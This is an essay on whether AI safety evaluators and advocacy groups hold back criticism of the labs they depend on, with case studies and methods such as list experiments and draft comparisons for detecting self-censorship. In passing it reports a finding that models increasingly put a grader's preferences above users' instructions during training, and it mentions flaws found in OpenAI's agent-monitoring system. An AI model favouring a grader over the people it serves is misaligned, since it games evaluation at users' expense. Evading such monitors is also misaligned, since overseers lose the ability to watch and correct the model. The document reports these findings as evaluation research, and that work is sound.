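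In 2024, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder. Aschenbrenner says the company fired him for taking security concerns to its board. Futurism reported the same year that OpenAI had threatened to take back vested shares from departing employees who wouldn't sign restrictive agreements. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside the company on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI.

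In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three researchers asked the company to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for not giving details, but its remaining staff still have to guess what is allowed, the same problem Perry Link described with vague accusations in China.

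### Why evaluators are in a different position

The penalties that employees and subpoenaed groups faced are weak evidence that a lab would cut off an evaluator. A lab can replace an employee, and it has ordinary reasons to dismiss people who break its rules on secrets, but it would lose some credibility if it dropped an evaluator over a bad result. The subpoenas are even less comparable, because their recipients had no working relationship with OpenAI to lose.

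Limits on contact with a lab's employees can reduce what an evaluator learns. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees matter to outside assessors because "They help you find your blind spots." Under Apollo Research's new arrangement with OpenAI, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people.

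An employee who remembers what happened to Korbak may decide not to approach Apollo. Apollo would then learn less, even though it kept every model and document it was promised and OpenAI had taken no action against it.

The dismissals could also make evaluators more afraid than they need to be. In Ito and colleagues' survey, the detentions of a few scholars likewise made others more cautious. An evaluator that reads about the unlocked phones could come to think it is more likely to lose access, even if OpenAI never considered punishing an evaluator.

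### Evaluators that criticized a lab and kept their access

METR is the best test so far of what happens to critics, because it has published more criticism of labs than most of their partners have. In April 2025 it reported on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models and noted that it had evaluated them in a relatively short time. The director in the ten-day example deleted a similar complaint. METR lists its next partnership with OpenAI, on GPT-5, in August 2025, and others in November 2025 and June 2026.

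The Hugging Face investigation was a much harder test. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation, and METR hired him as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property out of view, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators got two days on site and were then invited back twice, for six days in total. Their August report helped start a national panic about AI safety.

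In October METR and Redwood published more unfavourable findings. In a separate exercise, they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

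By then METR had also hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of the leak, so OpenAI had an excuse if it wanted to drop METR. On 8 October Korbak wrote that he worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR.

Less than six weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR would look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR would set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI had also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitoring system, which METR had just criticized.

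### Narrower access than promised

The November agreements don't fully resolve Korbak's worry, because a lab could punish a critic by reducing its role rather than excluding it. The agreements offered less than the employee-like access that Altman had promised, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx's complaint that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

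The timing makes this explanation less likely. Altman made his promise on 12 September, more than two weeks after METR's Hugging Face report, so he already knew what METR was willing to publish. The leak inquiry started later, and a company worried about leaks would restrict every outsider, as OpenAI did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any request for more access, even though Transluce had no part in the Hugging Face investigation.

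OpenAI's explanation is that no standards exist yet for assessments of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Alternatively, the Hugging Face report may have made OpenAI's managers warier of outsiders in general. If so, one evaluator's criticism somewhat reduced the whole field's access, and comparing the four agreements wouldn't reveal this effect.

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, fits a little better with the fear that labs favour quiet partners. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, and that it will publish some of its findings, though their main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. But OpenAI might also have made the agreement because Goodfire's work is useful for fixing models, and outsiders can't tell how Goodfire's access compares with METR's.

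The other assessors also spoke publicly about the terms. Before its project began, Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's and promised to publish what it had requested and what OpenAI had declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo insisted on the right to explain in public how the conditions limit its work. OpenAI gave Apollo a larger project after their earlier joint studies had included an unflattering result, that models could increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as training went on.

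Anthropic has treated METR in much the same way. After METR bluntly reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May 2026, Anthropic gave it a partnership on Claude Opus 5.5 in September and employee-like access in October. METR also published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's next risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Its severe judgment of one document therefore didn't end the relationship. But Anthropic had invited METR to review its reports, and it might have reacted worse to an uninvited attack on its conduct.

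Comparing who took part in METR's larger exercises could provide another check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the one behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR ran a second exercise from August to October. A lab that disliked the first could have declined to join the second. Its absence wouldn't prove a grudge, but it would give outsiders a reason to ask why.

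The case of METR and OpenAI may not be typical. After Hugging Face, OpenAI was under intense public pressure to let outsiders in, and dropping the best-known evaluator would have made the news. A small university group that asks for free tokens has no such protection, because hardly anyone would notice if a lab ignored its next application.

### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, does not test models, but it has interviewed lab employees and advertised some lab vacancies. For years its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, whose connections to Anthropic had drawn complaints. If 80,000 Hours criticized a lab, the lab could refuse interviews, or a funder with friends there could give less money.

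In late 2026 its host Rob Wiblin devoted an episode to recent scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that, he said, "warranted giving them hell". He went into most detail about Anthropic, which had privately circulated a draft federal bill on AI. Under the draft, the federal government could stop a lab from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and persuaded a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also have barred states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluation.

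Wiblin called the bill "really wrong-headed" and urged Anthropic's employees to object to it. He did accept that a company the Trump administration had treated with hostility had reason not to want the federal executive to have wide discretion. He said the reasons the researchers reported for the dismissals at OpenAI were weak and probably pretextual.

The criticism was sharp, and it was aimed at the lab with the closest links to 80,000 Hours' main funder. In response to the wider outcry over the bill, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law. Wiblin thought the rewrite would still leave states unable to halt a model themselves.

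It is too early to know whether 80,000 Hours has suffered for its criticism. Lost interviews would take months to notice, and guests who decline can say they are too busy. One reason to expect restraint, according to Wiblin, is that labs fear their own staff will conclude that they are "the bad guys" and become harder to hire and keep. 80,000 Hours has unusual influence over this because it advises people on whether to work at labs. Labs may need its goodwill about as much as it needs theirs, which isn't true of most small research groups.

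### Grades from a group that needs little from labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, grades AI companies on their safety practices. It relies far less on labs than METR does, since a 2021 cryptocurrency donation gave it hundreds of millions of dollars and its graders work mostly from public documents. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the July 2026 grades, for which seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators.

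The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds. The institute failed xAI even though Elon Musk, who controls the company, gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

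These overall verdicts are harsher than METR's usually are, but this doesn't show that METR is holding back. METR studies particular models and documents and doesn't grade companies. Axios also notes that the institute's panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI. Reviewers who already held those views would probably give low grades even if everyone in the field spoke freely.

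The only thing the institute wants from companies is answers to its survey. Five of the nine replied in 2026, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Three of those four are the companies that failed, but they weren't necessarily retaliating. The reviewers relied mainly on what companies disclose, so a company that discloses little could both ignore the survey and get a bad grade. According to the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, companies at first had little or no interest in taking part, so participation grew even though no company was getting good grades.

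### Can anyone estimate a rate?

| Case | Tie at stake | Known penalty | Evidence about evaluators' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits subpoenaed by OpenAI, 2025 | Little or none | Legal demands for documents | Weak: OpenAI cited a lawsuit |
| Independent testers, by 2024 | Ordinary user accounts | Suspension | Weak: may punish testing, not criticism |
| OpenAI's three researchers, 2026 | Their jobs | Dismissal, for disputed reasons | Weak: employees, and a leak inquiry |
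| METR's criticism of OpenAI, 2025–26 | Unreleased models, tokens, internal data | None known, though access fell short of Altman's promise | Moderate: renewed after damaging reports |
| METR's criticism of Anthropic, 2026 | Unreleased models, tokens, internal data | None known, and access grew | Moderate: Anthropic had invited the review |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Interviews, job listings, a funder's goodwill | None known | Weak: too recent |
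| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Survey answers | None clearly linked to its grades | Weak: little to lose |

There are too few cases here to estimate how often labs cut off critics. METR made four usable criticisms: the short testing time in 2025, the review of Anthropic's report, the Hugging Face investigation and the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. It kept working with the lab after each one. But if labs dropped critics 20% of the time, there would still be a 41% chance (0.8 to the fourth power) that four criticisms in a row would go unpunished. That chance would fall below 5% only after 14 in a row. If labs dropped critics 5% of the time, the break-even point in the earlier decision example, it would take 59.

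Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the four cases as independent when they involve one prominent evaluator and two labs. It also leaves out any criticism that METR judged too dangerous to publish. Counts of penalized analysts and China scholars have the same gap. Still, the cases are evidence that serious criticism doesn't always end a relationship with OpenAI or Anthropic.

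Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI declined could make a better estimate possible. If several evaluators did this for a few years, researchers could compare the share of requests that labs refused before and after each critical report. This would also show smaller penalties, such as when a lab keeps an evaluator but starts turning down its requests.

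## How to tell self-censorship from agreement

A full record of the requests labs turned down would show how labs treat critics, but not which organizations had kept a criticism to themselves.

### What silence shows

Suppose 200 organizations learn that a lab has done something questionable. Half think the lab did nothing wrong, and half disapprove but are afraid to say so. Of the 100 that agree with the lab, 95 publish no criticism and five complain about some detail. Of the 100 that are afraid, 90 publish no criticism and ten let some slip. Of the 185 silent organizations, 90, or 49%, are censoring themselves. Learning that an organization is silent therefore barely changes the probability that it is censoring itself, which was 50% to begin with.

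An observation helps distinguish self-censorship from agreement only if one would produce it much more often than the other. Suppose 100 organizations agree with the lab they depend on, and 100 others are afraid to criticize it. A second lab, to which none of them has ties, does the same thing as the first. Perhaps 10 of the organizations that agree with the first lab would criticize only the second by accident, because they were busy that month. If 60 of the frightened organizations would also criticize only the second lab, then 60 of the 70 organizations that did so, or 86%, are censoring themselves.

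All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often honest or frightened organizations behave in these ways. The result depends heavily on them:

| What the observer sees | Chance if the organization agrees with the lab | Chance if it censors itself | Probability of self-censorship, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.95 | 0.90 | 49% |
| Criticism of an untied lab, silence about a tied one | 0.10 | 0.60 | 86% |
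| The same, with a good reason to judge the labs differently | 0.40 | 0.60 | 60% |

If the lab an organization depends on shortened its tests for a small revision of an old model, while another lab did so for an entirely new one, many honest organizations would criticize only the second lab. Silence about the first lab is then much weaker evidence of fear.

The 86% also depends on how common self-censorship is, and it falls to 40% if only 10% of organizations censor themselves. Critics who look for the pattern will also find it in honest organizations, because two of every 20 would show it on these assumptions. A second instance at the same organization would raise 86% to 97%, but only if the two instances were independent. They would not be if the organization simply had a higher opinion of one lab, because that opinion would produce both.

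### Private and public statements

What people at an organization say in private can be much stronger evidence than its public silence. In a passage from *Private Truths, Public Lies* reproduced in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, the economist Timur Kuran defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference as what they convey to others. He defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

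The director in the ten-day example would be falsifying her preference if she told a friend the testing was a disgrace and then praised it on a panel. Deleting a paragraph fits the definition less well, because it conveys approval only to readers who would have expected her to object. Kuran's term covers pressure from any direction, so someone at a campaigning group who admires a lab in private and attacks it in public is also falsifying their preference.

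To compare private opinions with public statements, a researcher needs a reliable record of the private opinions, such as an email, a memo or the recollection of somebody who was there. But people may exaggerate in private too, for example to fit in at dinner with fierce critics of a lab. People also rightly demand more evidence for a published accusation than for a complaint to a friend. A careful internal memo is therefore better evidence than an angry message, though it may give only the opinion of one analyst who lost a fair argument with colleagues. If the record became public through a leak or a lawsuit, someone probably picked out the most embarrassing parts.

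### Surveys that hide the answer

Researchers can also ask people directly, if those people trust that nobody will trace their answers. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) lists four conditions that must all hold for a sensitive question to produce a biased answer. The respondent has in mind a judge (who could be a lab, a director or their own conscience), thinks the judge could learn or guess the answer, believes they know which answer the judge prefers, and expects some harm from giving a different one. Anonymity removes the second condition if respondents believe in it.

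In a list experiment, people say how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, which hides their answer about any single item. In a Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen group heard four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing politicians' posters. A second group heard the same four and a fifth, receiving money from a party or politician. For a third group, the fifth item was voting for someone because of such money. Subtracting the first group's average count from the second or third group's average gives the share of people to whom that group's fifth item applies.

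The list experiment and a direct question gave similar results on whether people had received money, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for whether the money had influenced them. People seem to have admitted receiving money more readily than being influenced by it, and evaluators might do the same. METR openly discloses its free tokens, but anyone there would find it harder to admit that the tokens had changed a report.

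A list experiment could estimate how common self-censorship is by asking people at AI safety organizations how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which ones. One randomly chosen group would see four statements, and another would see the same four plus "I removed a criticism of a lab that I believed was correct because I feared the lab's reaction". If the average count was 1.8 without the fifth statement and 2.1 with it, the estimate would be that it applies to 30% of respondents. The method still exposes anyone to whom all five statements apply. It also misses self-censorship that people don't recognize in themselves, since a director who thinks of her deletion as prudence would leave it out of her count.

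The greater difficulty is that list experiments need large samples. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. By their formula, a list experiment with 300 AI safety staff would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. With 40 people, the margin would be about 57 points, roughly twice that of the coin-toss technique described earlier.

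A direct question can therefore be the better choice even if some people lie. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is preferable only if lying distorts the direct answer by more than 5.6 points. With 300 respondents, the threshold would be about 10 points. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the distortion was typically smaller than 10 points.

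In 21 studies, people overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points on average, according to the corrected figures. Fear of a lab should distort answers less than fear of an authoritarian government, although staff at a small evaluator may feel less anonymous.

A survey can't show whether a particular organization is censoring itself, but it can provide a better starting probability for the calculation. If 30% of organizations censored themselves, the probability that an organization was doing so, given that it criticized only the lab it had no ties to, would rise to 72% instead of 86%.

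### When a tie ends

The before-and-after comparison proposed earlier looks for a fall in criticism when a tie to a lab begins, but the end of a tie may be more revealing. In *Power*, Lukes (2021) suggests watching how people behave in "abnormal times", when whoever has power over them loses some of it. His example is how Czechs reacted when controls relaxed in 1968. He thinks such evidence can be instructive, though never conclusive.

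Suppose a lab ends all its outside testing to save money, and an evaluator then publishes old criticisms of the lab. Dated notes show that its staff already believed these criticisms while they had access. That would be fairly strong evidence that their tie to the lab had kept them quiet. But a confidentiality agreement might also have expired at that time, as the two-year limit in OpenAI's published excerpt allows. If the lab had dropped only this evaluator, anger might also lead its staff to judge old events more harshly. If the evaluator stayed silent, that wouldn't prove it agreed with the lab, because it might still hope to regain access.

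Lukes also looks for evidence in how people respond, in normal times, to chances to escape a subordinate position. He points out that members of the lowest group in India's caste system, the Untouchables, at various times converted in large numbers to religions that preached equality. This suggests that they had not accepted the caste system, though many observers thought that lower castes did.

A donor could test for self-censorship in AI safety by promising to replace the free tokens of any evaluator that loses them after publishing a criticism of a lab. If evaluators then criticized labs more, fear of losing tokens had probably been holding some criticism back. They might also become more critical because they assumed the donor wanted them to, so the promise would have to come from someone with no known quarrel with labs. If nothing changed, the evaluators might agree with the labs, or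 they might be afraid of losing early access to models, which no donor can replace.

### Tied and untied labs

The comparison between labs that raised the figure to 86% is easier to make than most because it requires only public documents. A researcher needs similar acts by two labs that were equally visible to outsiders and equally within the organization's remit. For example, Habryka remarked that criticizing Anthropic was still slightly risky after Open Philanthropy had stopped minding criticism of OpenAI. If grantees shared his impression, they should have become more willing to criticize OpenAI than Anthropic for similar conduct. But OpenAI also gave people new things to criticize in that period, so counting complaints about each company would not be enough.

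A difference in treatment may have causes other than fear or agreement. A tie often comes with an NDA and a contact at the lab whom the organization can call, so contractual silence or strategic restraint would often produce the same pattern. Suppose a third group of 100 organizations keeps quiet for one of these reasons and shows the pattern as often as the frightened group does. Then 60 of the 130 organizations with the pattern, or 46%, are censoring themselves. The observer can be fairly sure that the tie made a difference, because it did for 120 of the 130, but not that fear was the reason. Using only public facts, as in the before-and-after study, removes most of the contractual cases.

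Comparing an organization's criticism of its partner lab with its criticism of other labs can mislead, because the organization might criticize a competitor to please its partner, or criticize its partner harshly to prove its independence. The comparison also fails if an evaluator works with every lab it writes about. METR has published partnerships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a researcher would have to use Chinese labs or another company without ties to METR as the comparison, and those differ from METR's partners in many other ways.

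### Drafts and published texts

An evaluator's drafts can show that one person wrote a criticism and another removed it. But much of this is ordinary editing, since first drafts contain errors and exaggerations. A reviewer should therefore compare the evaluator's drafts about labs it depends on with its drafts about other labs. Suppose it removed 12 of 40 critical sentences (30%) about labs it depends on and 3 of 30 (10%) about other labs. The 10% is a rough estimate of how much it cuts in normal editing, and the other 20 percentage points need another explanation. The lab's own review under an NDA may account for part of the difference, so the reviewer would want the version from before the lab saw the text.

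The reviewer should look for softened sentences as well as missing ones. For *A Qualitative Approach to Spiral of Silence Research*, Ryan (2011) interviewed 19 people about times they had censored themselves, and one strategy he identified was holding back the full force of an opinion. He chose these people because they had held back, so his study is useful for learning what to look for but can't be used to estimate how common self-censorship is.

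Even a complete set of drafts omits anything staff never wrote down, including what they discussed only in person because they expected an outsider to read the drafts. Finding many deletions is therefore stronger evidence that staff were afraid than finding few is that they were frank.

### Studying an issue that nobody raised

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes describes in detail, the political scientist Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had made dirty air a political issue long before others. He compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

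US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson argued that for years people in Gary didn't raise the issue of air pollution because they anticipated how US Steel would react. The company had done nothing to stop them, but its "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough. One campaigner recalled that company executives would nod sympathetically, agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. He thought an open fight might have achieved something. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become much of an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

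His method could be adapted to AI safety. A researcher would choose a problem that nearly any organization in the field should care about, such as labs shortening their safety tests. They would then compare when organizations with similar expertise and remits, but different levels of dependence on labs, first mentioned the problem in public. An evaluator with a legal right of access would be the nearest equivalent of East Chicago. The researcher would also have to show how dependence kept people quiet, for example through interviews.

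The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected to this kind of study. He argued that an infinite number of things don't happen, and that outsiders have no business picking out the ones that matter to them but not to the community. A hostile critic could list fifty things an evaluator has never said. Polsby was willing to count outcomes that many people in the community wanted and failed to get. For AI safety, this suggests studying an organization's silence only on criticisms that fall under its own published standards or that other qualified people have made.

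Raymond Wolfinger objected that when people don't act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone's power stopped them or the theory is wrong. Lukes replies that someone may have exercised power even if it is hard to prove. He thinks Crenson had good grounds for assuming that people in Gary would rather not be poisoned, provided they wouldn't lose their jobs because of cleaner air.

If residents of a US Steel town kept quiet about pollution because they thought cleaner furnaces would be too expensive for the mill, they were weighing one good against another. If they kept quiet because they thought the company would punish the town for complaining, they were censoring themselves. Similarly, an evaluator might not ask for longer tests because it believes the delay would do more harm than good.

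Gary also had a strong party organization and East Chicago did not, so the company may not explain the whole difference. The comparison of 51 cities makes coincidence less likely. But the leaders may have judged industry powerful partly because they noticed that nobody challenged it.

Organizations may also stay silent without being afraid. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that both sides in this debate ignored the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from something but each person prefers to leave the work to others. Crenson himself observed that clean air benefits each resident a little, while its costs fall heavily on one industry. Similarly, each evaluator might leave it to the others to complain about short tests. Keith Dowding calls it luck when a party gets its way without having to act.

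Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that powerful actors can make joint action harder, sometimes without intending to. They agree with Dowding that researchers must show that power is at work, not infer it from an undesirable result. The comparison between labs helps here. An organization that leaves criticism to others should do so whether or not it has a tie to the lab. If it speaks up only about labs it has no tie to, the collective action problem can't be the whole explanation.

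### When agreement and dependence come together

Filtering, which Egeland and Pelopidas found among nuclear-policy analysts, can create a large gap in criticism between organizations with and without access to labs, even if nobody is afraid. Suppose ten organizations are inclined to trust labs and criticize 20% of the shortfalls they notice, and ten are sceptical and criticize 60%. Labs give access to eight of the trusting organizations and two of the sceptical ones. The ten with access criticize 28% of shortfalls on average, and the ten without criticize 52%. Comparing each organization with its own past would remove this gap, unless its opinion of labs changed at about the time it sought access.

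Ties to labs can also change what people sincerely believe. Lukes and Haglund mention adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they think they can have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Staff who know that they can't safely complain about short tests may come to feel that the complaint was petty. Lukes and Haglund also note that others can shape a person's beliefs by controlling information. A lab that decides which files an evaluator sees could influence the evaluator's conclusions while leaving it free to publish them.

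Access to a lab can change an evaluator's mind for a good reason, for example by showing that ten days of testing were enough. Two checks could help tell this from self-censorship. First, if the staff have learned something general about how long tests need to be, they should also stop criticizing ten-day tests of similar models at labs they have no ties to. Second, an independent expert who reads the same files should reach much the same conclusion. The expert would need to be able to ask for other files, because otherwise this check would miss any bias caused by the lab's choice of files.

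The remedy depends on whether a tie to a lab has frightened people or changed their minds. Anonymous surveys and joint statements can bring out criticism that people are hiding, but they don't help when staff no longer have any. Rotating evaluators, or adding a reviewer who has never worked with the lab, would be more useful in that case.

Fear and agreement can also be present in the same person. Suppose the director doubts the figure of ten days and also expects to lose access if she publishes it, and either reason alone would make her delete the paragraph. If asked whether she would publish if the lab couldn't retaliate, she could honestly say no. Lukes discusses cases like this, in which two causes are each sufficient, and thinks it pointless to ask which one made the difference. By the definition used here, she isn't censoring herself, because she wouldn't have made the criticism anyway.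 But if a second source later confirms the ten days and she still doesn't publish, only the fear is left to explain it. So researchers can sometimes tell the two reasons apart by waiting until one no longer applies.

Fear may more often affect how much evidence people ask for. A director might accept one source for a compliment to the lab but insist on three for a complaint. She would think she was being careful, and each decision would look reasonable to a colleague. Someone could detect the bias only by comparing the evidence behind many favourable and unfavourable statements.

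### Tests an organization could run on itself

An evaluator could run most of these tests more easily than outsiders could, because it has its own drafts, knows what its contracts forbid and can ask its staff what they think. It could start by logging every criticism it removes from a draft. Whoever cuts the criticism would record the reason at the time, choosing among confidentiality, weak evidence, a plan to raise the issue privately with the lab, and concern about the lab's reaction. After a year or two, the evaluator could check whether staff gave "weak evidence" as the reason more often when the lab was a partner.

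An editor who fears a lab's reaction may sincerely believe that the evidence is weak. A colleague who doesn't know which lab is involved could judge the same paragraph as a check. METR's codenames for unreleased models and their makers would make this easier, although its confidentiality rules would have to allow the colleague to read the text. Details of the model might still reveal the lab.

The evaluator could also decide before each evaluation what it will report about any lab, such as how many days the lab spent on testing and how many it promised. If the evaluator wrote this into its agreement with the lab, the lab would have accepted the disclosure in advance, and readers would notice if a report left it out. When the director chooses a private phone call over publishing, she could set a deadline for the lab to act and reconsider publishing then.

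An anonymous question to staff would be worth asking even in a small organization. If three of 30 people said they had cut a criticism out of fear, the director would know that it happens in her own office, though she would learn nothing precise about the field. The list experiment would be useless with so few people.

These checks would miss any criticism that nobody thought of making, and outsiders would have little reason to believe an evaluator that tested itself and announced that it had passed. The evaluator could let an independent reader, bound by the same NDA, inspect the log and publish only the number of criticisms the evaluator removed and the reasons it recorded. It would have to accept that the number might be embarrassing.
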